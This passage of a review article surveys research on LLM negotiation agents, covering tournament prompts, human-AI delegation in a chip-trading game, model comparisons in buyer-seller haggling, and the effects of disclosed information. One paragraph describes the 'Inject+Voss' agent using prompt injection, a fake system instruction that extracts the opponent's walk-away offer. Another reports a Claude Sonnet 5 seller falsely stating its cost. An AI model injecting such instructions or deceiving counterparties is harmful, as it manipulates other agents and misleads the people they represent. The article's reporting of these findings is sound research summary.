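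An agent could be friendly without being generous. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" read "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", and instructed the agent to build rapport above all and to use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible out of the deal. This agent reached deals reliably, claimed plenty of value for itself and still left a good impression.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its prompt used chain-of-thought, a technique that makes the model write out its reasoning before it acts. Before each of nearly 400 negotiations, the agent went through its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, and the point at which it should walk away. Negotiation textbooks recommend this, but people seldom have the time or patience to do it thoroughly. Prompts like this also help an agent follow its user's wishes more closely, because the agent has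 written down its limits before the other side starts to argue.

The agent "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, a trick that works only on machines. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". A language model receives both its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and if it confuses the two, the opponent can give it orders. Once it had the other agent's limit, Inject+Voss could reject any worse offer.

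In one competition, an agent was among the best at claiming value but came in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents, which counted towards the ranking. Someone using an agent to sell one bicycle to a stranger might not mind that. The overall ranking reflects what the organizers chose to reward, so a person who cares only about money should look at the value claimed instead.

### Does warmth cause better deals?

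The entrants chose their own prompts, so the link between warmth and good results is a correlation. A person who thinks of building rapport may also think of setting a walk-away price, and the walk-away price could explain the good results. An agent's tournament result also depends on which opponents entered. The Art of the Deal might have placed much higher against agents that never walked out.

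To test whether warmth helps an agent bargain, a researcher can change only the agent's warmth and run it against the same opponents again. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose doing this on a large scale. A researcher would set an agent to, say, 50 out of 100 for warmth and 50 for dominance, check with personality tests and human ratings that it behaves accordingly, and then vary the settings in small steps. Agents suit this better than people, who interpret "be somewhat warm" in their own ways and react to a hostile opponent. The paper contains a method and a list of questions, but no new results on whether warmth helps. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that a step from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that the same settings may produce a different personality in another model.

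Earlier experiments, mostly with people, did vary warmth directly, and their results are less encouraging than the tournament's. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating with warmth in distributive negotiations is surprisingly counter-productive*, found that a warm style led to worse economic results in bargaining where one side's gain is the other's loss. Vaccaro and Curhan cite another study in which strategic displays of positive emotion made deals more likely and won concessions. They also cite evidence that agreeable and extraverted people do worse when they haggle over a fixed amount, but not when there are several issues to trade off.

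In *The effect of virtual agent warmth on human-agent negotiation*, people bargained with two versions of the same software agent, one warmer than the other. They were more satisfied with the warmer version, more willing to negotiate with it again and more likely to recommend it. But warmth did not affect how often they reached a deal, how long the negotiation took or what each side gained.

There is less evidence on agents facing other agents. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (2025) describes simulated price bargaining by negotiators with assigned personality traits. Agreeableness and extraversion affected how well the negotiators reached their goals, so an assigned personality can affect more than tone. In Project Deal, however, instructions to bargain aggressively had only a weak effect.

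These results fit together if warmth mainly keeps talks going. It would help in a tournament where agents often walk out, and do little when the two sides would have reached a deal anyway. In a simple negotiation over price, it could even cost money if the other side takes friendliness as a sign that it can get more. Nobody has yet tested this by varying warmth and the risk of a walkout in the same experiment. The competition is nearly two years old, and later models may be less likely to walk out over an unfriendly tone.

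### Adviser, coach or delegate

So far the principal has written instructions and then stepped back. People can also keep a hand in the negotiation. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three ways to divide the work:

- An adviser suggests a move and explains it, and the person accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion.
- A coach waits for the person to draft a move and then comments on it.
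- A delegate makes the move itself. The person can read its reasons but can't stop it.

The experiment had 243 participants in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew only what the colours were worth to them. On each turn one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately said yes or no. If both said yes, the computer picked one of them at random for the swap. A game lasted nine turns. Every group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order, and players could do without the help on any turn. All three kinds of help used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

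Zhu and colleagues took their baseline from an earlier study of the same game, in which groups of people without AI realized 53.7% of the largest possible surplus. In simulations, groups made up entirely of their own agents realized 59.5%. The table gives changes from the 53.7% baseline in percentage points.

| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Used it for at least one offer | Change in the group's gains | Estimated change per user |
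|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 | +4.3 |

The remaining 21% of participants wanted no AI at all. People who liked the adviser often mentioned control, and one praised it because "I still have full control". Nobody had told the participants that the agent played better than the average person, so those who limited or refused its help had no particular reason to accept more.

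Only the delegate seems to have raised the groups' gains much, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table. Taken alone, the increase of 8.4 points has a p-value of 0.033, which means that a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if delegates had no effect. But Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They still call the increase significant in their abstract. The estimate for individual users is even less certain, and it includes whatever they gained from the other players' delegates.

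The effect is also suspiciously large. An increase of 8.4 points would put these groups at about 62%, above the simulated groups in which agents made every move, even though people in the delegate games made more than half of the accepted offers themselves. Some of the increase is probably due to luck or to differences between these participants and those in the earlier study.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to people filtering out good advice. When players used the adviser, accepted offers created an average joint surplus of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for offers that players in the same games made alone. On their own, people preferred cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, even when an uneven swap would have left both sides better off. Many changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions and went back to such cautious swaps, whereas the delegate's offers reached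 the other players unedited.

The time limit may have made this worse. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 seconds to answer, which left less time to think about its suggestion. Zhu and colleagues say the delay pushed people towards quick moves of their own. A seller with more time to consider an adviser's suggestion may follow it more often.

A player's delegate didn't seem to gain at the others' expense. Zhu and colleagues estimate that delegates raised the gains of players who weren't using AI by 21.6%, because the delegates made better offers. The offers that people made alone were also better in these games, creating 3.11 on average. But players chose when to delegate, so that average may be higher simply because they kept the turns on which they had already spotted a good trade and handed over the difficult ones.

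Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts by default but the person has a short time to veto each move. That would suit people who value control, and it might have let the Facebook seller reject the low offer his agent accepted for his keyboard. But people who distrust lopsided swaps could again block good ones.

Delegation helps in the chip game partly because players can find swaps that benefit both sides. When a single bicycle is for sale, a delegate can help both sides only by closing a deal that the buyer and seller would have missed on their own.

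## One buyer against one seller: what different models obtain

In the car experiment by Imas and colleagues, people wrote their own prompts, and a better model made little difference. Other researchers gave every agent the same prompt and changed only the model. The results differed enough to matter to anyone who buys or sells through an agent, but the more capable model didn't always get the better deal.

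### A simulated shop

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the chip game) ran one of the first large comparisons. They collected 100 products, including phones, cars and houses, and had agents built on nine models haggle over 50 of them. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

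The agents bargained over each product five times, each time with a different buyer budget: 20% above retail, exactly retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, exactly wholesale, and 20% below wholesale. With the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a percentage of the retail price. It isn't a share of the surplus, because it leaves out what the shop paid. A 6% discount on a bicycle that retails at 100 takes most of the shop's margin if the shop paid 92 for it, but little if the shop paid 50.

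OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, did best as both buyer and seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst. Among six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers.

The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points across buyers, but GPT-3.5 gives way to every buyer, so its results as a seller don't separate good buyers from bad ones. The same pattern appears against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the experiment. In 39 cases that ended in a deal under every pairing compared, the discount was 6.1% when DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 raised it to 17.4%, while replacing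 the buyer with GPT-3.5 lowered it only to 3.0%.

Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 took both sides, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. The 14% is the fall in the sale price, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. Profit falls by much more because the seller's cost stays the same. A shop that pays 80 for a bicycle and sells it for 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of its revenue and 70% of its profit.

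Buyers with bigger budgets got worse deals. The average discount differed by nearly 9 points between budget levels, and agents that could afford the full retail price tended to accept any offer within budget, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. Part of this gap exists because an agent that keeps to a budget below retail can buy only at a discount. Stronger evidence comes from some of the older and smaller models, which paid more than retail when their budget allowed it. In the transcripts, the seller asked early on what the buyer could spend, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match. A user who tells an agent how much money they have may therefore pay more.

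Agents also broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The lowest rates among the models were 0.4% for buyers and 0.3% for sellers. Breaches were more common when the budget was low and walking away was often the right choice. Some weak buyers neither went over budget nor walked away. After the seller had named its lowest price, they kept asking for a discount until round 30.

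Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

### The Yale tournament

In December 2026 Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner. The announcement's description matches the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, in which o3 ranked first as both buyer and seller.

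All 25 pairings of the five models bargained over the same 600 listings, which came from Craigslist and Amazon. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings but not in the other 200. The seller posted a price first, the buyer answered, and they had ten rounds to agree. The table covers the 400 listings where both sides could benefit, and its last two columns count failed talks as zero.

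| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | As buyer, with failed talks | As seller, with failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Results differed more between individual pairings. An o3 buyer got 61.8% of the surplus against a DeepSeek-V3 seller, while a Gemini-2.5-Flash buyer got 11.6% against an o3 seller. For the bicycle with a surplus of 40, those shares mean prices of about 75 and 95.

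Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to its pattern of offers. It opened at about three times its cost, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then cut its remaining margin by an average of 55% each round. A seller with a cost of 60 who followed this pattern would ask for about 182, then 115, then 85. Lowering the price in steps lets the seller find out how high a price each buyer will accept, and so charge different buyers different prices. o3 took 88% of the surplus when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 68% when selling to a copy of itself.

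As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash instead gave up about two thirds of its remaining gain each round and had the shortest negotiations. It still reached a deal in only 86% of the talks where a gain was possible, compared with 98% for o3.

o3's results seem to conflict with the MIT competition, where, as Walsh reports, aggressive agents more often ended in an impasse. One likely reason is that o3 was aggressive only at the start. Its openings were also less outrageous than they sound. In the Craigslist listings, the seller's cost was between 30% and 45% of the advertised price, so three times the cost was usually close to that price or somewhat above it. An owner who asks 182 for a bicycle that shops sell for 100 might get no reply at all.

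The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across five models. Nobody kept the model the same and changed only its opening price. Since every agent's prompt recommended high openings and measured concessions, the tournament partly tested which models could follow that advice.

A strong agent could also push a weak one past its limit. In the 200 cases with no possible gain, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 9.5% of the time. o3 hardly ever made this mistake. A user with a weaker agent could therefore get a deal that is worse than no deal, as well as a smaller share of the gain from good deals.

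### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu chose a harder task than the sale of a bicycle, where the two sides only have to agree on a price. In their task, a shop orders goods from a supplier before it knows how many it will sell, and the two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, which the payment divides between them.

The supplier makes each unit for 30 and the shop resells it for 60, but unsold units bring in nothing. Demand averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one, and only the shop knows which it faces. At these prices, the best order equals average demand. If the shop orders 80 units in a strong market, it can expect to sell about 76 and take in 4,561. Production costs 2,400, which leaves a surplus of 2,161. The shop and supplier would split this evenly if the shop paid about 3,480. In a weak market,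 the largest surplus is 961.

A shop in a strong market therefore has a reason to act as if its market were weak, because the supplier would then settle for less. Liang and Xu compare the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best response to the other and updates its beliefs sensibly after every offer. Players in this equilibrium settle in the first or second round, after 1.25 rounds on average.

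The nine models are a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of three providers. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with itself.

| Tier | Efficiency | Average rounds | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

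Better models found better contracts but took longer to agree on them. With discount factors between 0.9 and 0.4, delay alone wasted 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus. Failed talks and poorly chosen contracts raised the total loss to between 25% and 39%. After accounting for delay, the flagship models had no advantage.

Whether this matters depends on how long a round takes. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat their discounted figures as a stress test. The figures may be more realistic for a firm where a manager has to approve every offer.

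Two baseline models, the only ones in the study without built-in step-by-step reasoning, produced nearly all the loss-making contracts. Such contracts made up 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. Many of the errors were bad arithmetic. One buyer in a weak market offered 2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about 2,161, after wrongly calculating that it would make a small profit. A short program that calculates each side's profit before the agent signs would catch such errors.

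### Three providers, three habits

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-Max, the buyer made 1,405 on an average deal and the seller made 131. A difference in capability can't explain the uneven splits, because the buyer and seller were the same model.

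Liang and Xu then paired the three flagships with one another. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus, including the self-play results.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Max was the worst seller against every buyer and the best buyer against every seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest in mixed pairings, where its average share as a buyer was 67%, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. That comparison favors Gemini because its average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen's does not. Gemini-3-Pro still did best across both roles combined.

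The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of these habits. Gemini-3-Pro claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2 wrote about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max, as a seller, tended to add a margin to its cost. The differences between providers remained when Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, although some models' results changed. When GPT-5-mini played against itself, for instance, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%.

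Liang and Xu couldn't tell which part of a provider's training produces its models' habits, but a smaller experiment by Bergemann and colleagues shows that training can produce such habits. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When the model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, its share rose from 22% to 41%. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on the model's share of each deal. Walking away earned nothing on that part of the reward, even when it was the right choice, and the model's share fell back to 20%. When a larger version was the seller, the first step cut the proportion of successful talks from 97% to 49%, and the second raised it to 99%. The same model can thus hold out for good terms or rush to close, depending on how it was last trained.

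Within one provider's range, capability seems to matter more. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 42%. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the two buyers got 38% and 35%, a gap that could be chance with 240 negotiations per pairing. In the mixed pairings, GPT-5.2 earned an average of 931 as the seller, against 680 when GPT-5-mini sold to it.

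### Patience as an instruction

In Rubinstein's model, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. Patience helped the LLM agents too, but much less than the model predicts. When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the buyer got 71% of the surplus instead of the predicted 91%. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 40% instead of 13%. Reducing only the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share from about 51% to 25%, but the share didn't change.

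Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the split and attribute to it 90% of the variation their design explains. But the whole design explains only about 15% of the total variation, and the model's provider isn't one of the four factors in the calculation. Patience clearly matters, but the 90% figure doesn't show that it matters more than the choice of provider.

A principal who bargains through an agent can prompt it to act with a different level of patience from their own. Liang and Xu tested this by setting one agent's discount factor, a measure of patience, to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while keeping the other's at 0.9. They then valued the results using the principal's true level of patience.

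When gains kept 90% of their worth each round (a factor of 0.9), stating the true factor in the agent's prompt gave the best average result with all nine models for a seller, but with only four for a buyer. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more for its buyer when the prompt gave a factor of 0.7 instead, and GPT-5-mini earned 234 more. The agents may have wasted fewer rounds when the prompt said that delay would shrink their gains faster. When the seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better with a prompt that overstated it as 0.9.

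Choosing the best setting for each model and situation would have raised a patient buyer's payoff by 75 on average, about 5% of the average available surplus, and a patient seller's by 18. These estimates are probably too high, because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results. A firm would have to choose its setting using one batch of negotiations and test it on another.

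The prompts also told each agent how patient the other was. In an ordinary market, a seller can't read a buyer's prompt to find this out. Liang and Xu didn't test agents that lacked this information, so their results apply best where both sides' deadlines are known.

### Does the buyer or the seller have the edge?

On average, sellers took about 63% of the surplus in the Yale tournament, but buyers took 53.5% in Liang and Xu's self-play. A blog post on another set of negotiation tests is titled *llms better sellers than buyers*, but Liang and Xu cite work by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which agents did better as buyers.

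One difference is who names a price first. In the Yale experiment the seller always did, and Bergemann and colleagues attribute the sellers' lead to this. But it can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly when it played itself, while an o3 seller took 68% from an o3 buyer. Only some models use the first move well. In Liang and Xu's experiment, moving first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54% when they moved first and 53% when they didn't, although the prompts told both sides that the proposer gets the larger share.

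The studies also differ in who had private information. Yale's buyers and sellers each had a secret limit, whereas in Liang and Xu's contract only the buyer had a secret. The buyer's prompt had a heading about its "private advantage", and the seller's had one about its "information disadvantage". A model influenced by such headings may concede more easily as a seller. This could explain part of Qwen's results, although nobody has rerun the experiment without the headings.

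Later results only weakly support the finding by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that the seller's model matters more than the buyer's. In the Yale tournament, the gap between the best and worst models was 27 points for sellers and 23 for buyers. Among Liang and Xu's flagship models, changing the seller moved the split by 25 to 32 points, and changing the buyer moved it by 18 to 25. But nearly all of the seller effect comes from Qwen3-Max. Between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, changing the seller moved the split by at most 5 points, while changing the buyer moved it by 11 to 16. The seller's model probably looks so important when the sample includes a seller that concedes very easily.

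### When the stronger model wins

In several independent comparisons of models from the same provider, the stronger model did better. Gemini-2.5-Pro did better than Gemini-2.5-Flash in both roles in the Yale tournament, and larger versions of Qwen2.5 did better than smaller ones. In Project Deal, the stronger of two Claude models sold for more and bought for less, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

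Qwen's newer models are a possible exception. In self-play, the seller's share fell from 47% with the baseline model to 33% with the mid-tier one and 9% with the flagship. The stronger models may be better at taking surplus as buyers, or worse at keeping it as sellers. Separating these explanations would require testing all three sellers against the same buyer.

The two main studies seem to disagree about how models from different providers compare. In the Yale tournament, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro beat the other models in both roles, regardless of provider. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a flagship could be the best buyer and the worst seller. But the Yale models ranged from strong reasoning systems to cheap, fast ones, while Liang and Xu paired only flagships across providers. A large advantage in capability may be enough to overcome a model's bad bargaining habits, while between models of similar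 strength those habits may decide who gets the better deal. Liang and Xu go further and write that a provider's profile can override capability "outright", but they never tested this directly by pairing a flagship with a weaker model from another provider.

The task and the prompt can change a model's results as much as its opponent can. o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level in the simulated shop, but more than any other model in the Yale tournament. Yale's prompt included bargaining advice, and its agents made formal offers; either could have helped o3 close deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash settled quickly in the Yale tournament and had the worst results as a buyer. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where delay reduced the surplus, it finished in about 2.5 rounds, and the two sides together kept 79% of the possible surplus after discounting, more than with any flagship. This combined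 figure doesn't show that Flash would get a good share against a tougher opponent.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Newer models are better negotiators in general. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from business-school cases, puts the best agents at the level of MBA students. If the trend across Liang and Xu's tiers has continued, newer models also make fewer loss-making deals. The differences in habit may not shrink, since a developer can change them with each round of training. Liang and Xu advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before they delegate a negotiation. A firm that controls both agents can do this, but a person selling a bicycle usually won't know which model the buyer is using.

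## Trading several goods, and what each side knows about the other

The terms of a deal over several goods determine both how large the total gain is and how it is divided, whereas the price of a single bicycle only divides it. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, for example, the order quantity helped determine the size of the gain. An agent that bargains hard over several goods can therefore get more for itself while reducing the combined gain.

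### Gains from different tastes

Suppose A holds four units of good X, and B holds four units of good Y. A values each X at 2 and each Y at 5, while B values each X at 5 and each Y at 2. If they swap everything, A gives up goods it values at 8 and receives goods it values at 20, a gain of 12. B also gains 12, so the total gain is 24. If B had the same tastes as A, one side's gain from any swap would equal the other's loss.

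A can do better by asking for all four Y in return for only two X. A then gains 20 − 4 = 16, and B gains 10 − 8 = 2. B is still better off than without a deal, but the total gain falls from 24 to 18 because A keeps two units of X that B values more. Compared with the previous offer, A gains 4 more and B gains 10 less. An offer is extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total, relative to the offer before it.

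Extraction wastes value here because A and B have no money. If B could pay cash, A could propose the full swap plus a payment of 5 from B, which would give A 17 and B 7. Both would prefer that to 16 and 2. With goods alone, no other swap is better for both sides than 16 and 2, so A isn't making a mistake by asking for it.

Agents also miss gains that neither side has a reason to refuse. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations over several issues, in which LLM agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time. Only one of these deals (0.7%) was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet they failed to agree on that outcome in 76.6% of deals. Dishonesty explains little of the lost value, since the loss was 19.5% when agents disclosed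 their preferences honestly and 21.6% when they did so strategically, a difference that could be due to chance.

### People, language models and programmed traders

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with software in the same chip game used to test advisers, coaches and delegates. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. For the other colours, the computer assigned each player private values between 10 cents and a dollar. As in the car experiment, assigning the values kept personal taste out of the results. Each of the 216 human participants played two games and was paid their gains from one of them as a bonus.

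The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were conventional programs written for this game. Each tracked the values the other players might have and ruled out any that didn't fit their answers to earlier offers. It then proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming the others would accept anything that left them better off.

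The Bayesian agents realized 74% to 80% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o realized between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. Prompting the model to draft several offers and choose among them didn't help much.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player. The LLM agents often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. They also proposed swaps that would have lost them money more often than people did. Other LLM agents usually accepted, which used up chips early, so the agents sometimes couldn't take a better swap later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often turned them down.

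The greediest traders produced the largest total, and one likely reason is that the green chip works much like money. Demanding one more green chip moves 50 cents from one player to another without reducing their combined gain. A refusal also used up only one of the nine turns, and the Bayesian agents never turned down a small gain out of annoyance.

Each group contained only one kind of player, so the study can't show which kind would gain at the others' expense in a mixed market. A GPT-4o agent that gave chips away received similar gifts from the other two players. It would probably do worse against Bayesian agents, and Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit its willingness to concede. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

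### How exact values change a swap

To find the full swap in the example, A only needs to know that B prefers X to Y. But to know that B would still accept two X for four Y, A needs B's exact values. Knowing exact values could therefore help an agent extract more from the other side without helping the two find a better trade.

*Who Should Know What?* tests this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself. The researchers kept the markets and instructions fixed and changed only what the agents knew about one another.

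| Setting | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping goods | Only one's own values | Which goods the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |
| Selling one good | One's own limit and the range of possible limits | That some price would benefit both | The other side's exact limit |
| Auction | Only one's own limit | The order of buyers by valuation and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact limits |

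The researchers scored both the final outcome and the best offer that either agent made. Suppose A first proposes the full swap, worth 24 in total, but the two settle on four Y for two X, worth 18. The best offer scores 100% and the outcome 75%. The 25-point difference shows that one agent proposed a better trade but the pair didn't agree to it. If the best offer had also scored 75%, neither agent would have proposed a better trade than the one they agreed on.

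In each of the 90 markets in the main trading experiment, two agents had up to eight messages to agree on a swap of two goods. The table shows what share of the largest possible total gain four of the models achieved.

| Model | Knows the other side's ranking | Knows the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

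GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the gains from the rankings, so exact values could add little. The two models that did badly with rankings had much more room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have models that did better with exact values and models that did worse, so the provider alone doesn't predict the effect.

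The agents didn't have equal opportunities to extract gains from each other either, because an agent that cares less about which goods it holds can keep more of its own. In one of the study's markets, each agent has four units of its own good and one of the other's. A values each unit of its own good at 45 and each unit of B's at 55, while B values its own at 5 and A's at 95. Swapping four units for four gives A a gain of 40 and B a gain of 360. If A gives only one unit for B's four, A gains 175 and B gains 75. B can't do the same to A, because A gains so little from the full swap that any worse exchange rate would leave it with a loss.

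When the second agent, B, had the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with exact values, up from 0.63 with rankings. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the largest possible total, and A's fell by 22.5%. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, exact values raised both agents' gains in all three groups of markets. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with exact values, but its total gain still rose, so the number of such offers alone doesn't show whether the information did harm.

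A lower total gain isn't always a worse result. In the market with values of 45 and 55 against 5 and 95, the full swap produces a total gain of 400, but A gets only a tenth of it. Under Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two gains, A would give three units and receive four. A would then gain 85 and B 265. The total would fall to 350, but many people would consider this deal fairer.

### More goods, longer talks

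Rankings are less useful when there are many goods. With ten goods, agents also have to choose which ones to include, because some transfers lower the total gain. Swapping everything each side has in abundance is the best plan with two goods, but with ten it achieved only 43% to 72% of the largest possible gain. The number of possible swaps is enormous, and a ranking doesn't show how many units of one good would make up for another.

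Exact information therefore gained the advantage, improving the best offer for all ten models and the outcome for nine of them. GPT-6 Sol's outcome hardly changed, while GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gain. These trials used only six basic markets, each run twice with the names of the goods switched, and B had the better opportunity to extract value in the two-good versions. The effect had a consistent direction across models, but its size could differ in other markets.

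Conversation can partly replace disclosure, so an agent with time to ask questions may need less information from the marketplace. When talks were extended from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if each agent started out knowing only its own values, but only 2.8 points if both started out knowing each other's exact values.

### One price and the last offer

For the sale of a single good, *Who Should Know What?* scores how evenly the two sides share the surplus. The score is the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. The bicycle would score 1 at a price of 80 and about 0.44 at 95. Unlike in the swaps, a low score for a completed deal means only that the split was lopsided, not that any surplus was lost.

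Exact information made some models agree more often, but on less even terms. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Grok 4.7's agents proposed nearly even splits during these talks but didn't end up agreeing on them.

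The agent that sent the first message had a large advantage. When negotiations were limited to two messages, an offer and an answer, GPT-5.1 sellers that went first got 68.8% of the surplus in completed deals under coarse information and 97.3% under full information. When the buyer went first, sellers got 27.4% under coarse information and 0.4% under full information.

Longer talks reduced this advantage for most models, though in theory they shouldn't have. Each talk had a maximum of two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that started also had the last chance to make an offer. There was no penalty for waiting, so a starter that knew the other side's limit could hold out until its final turn and then demand almost the whole surplus. Grok 4.7 came close to this. With six messages and exact information, its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus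 when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

GPT-5.1 sometimes bargained this way too. With exact information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer. Most other models used the extra messages to settle nearer the middle. Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored an average of 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

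Hiding each side's limit from the other also caused problems. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and offered 26 as its best price. The seller refused, and they made no deal. In other talks where Claude Sonnet 5 didn't know the other side's limit, it tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have lost it money, even though its written reasoning had recommended rejection in 11 of those cases. The software blocked these deals. Claude Sonnet 5 never made this mistake when it knew the other side's exact limit.

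### An auction with nothing hidden

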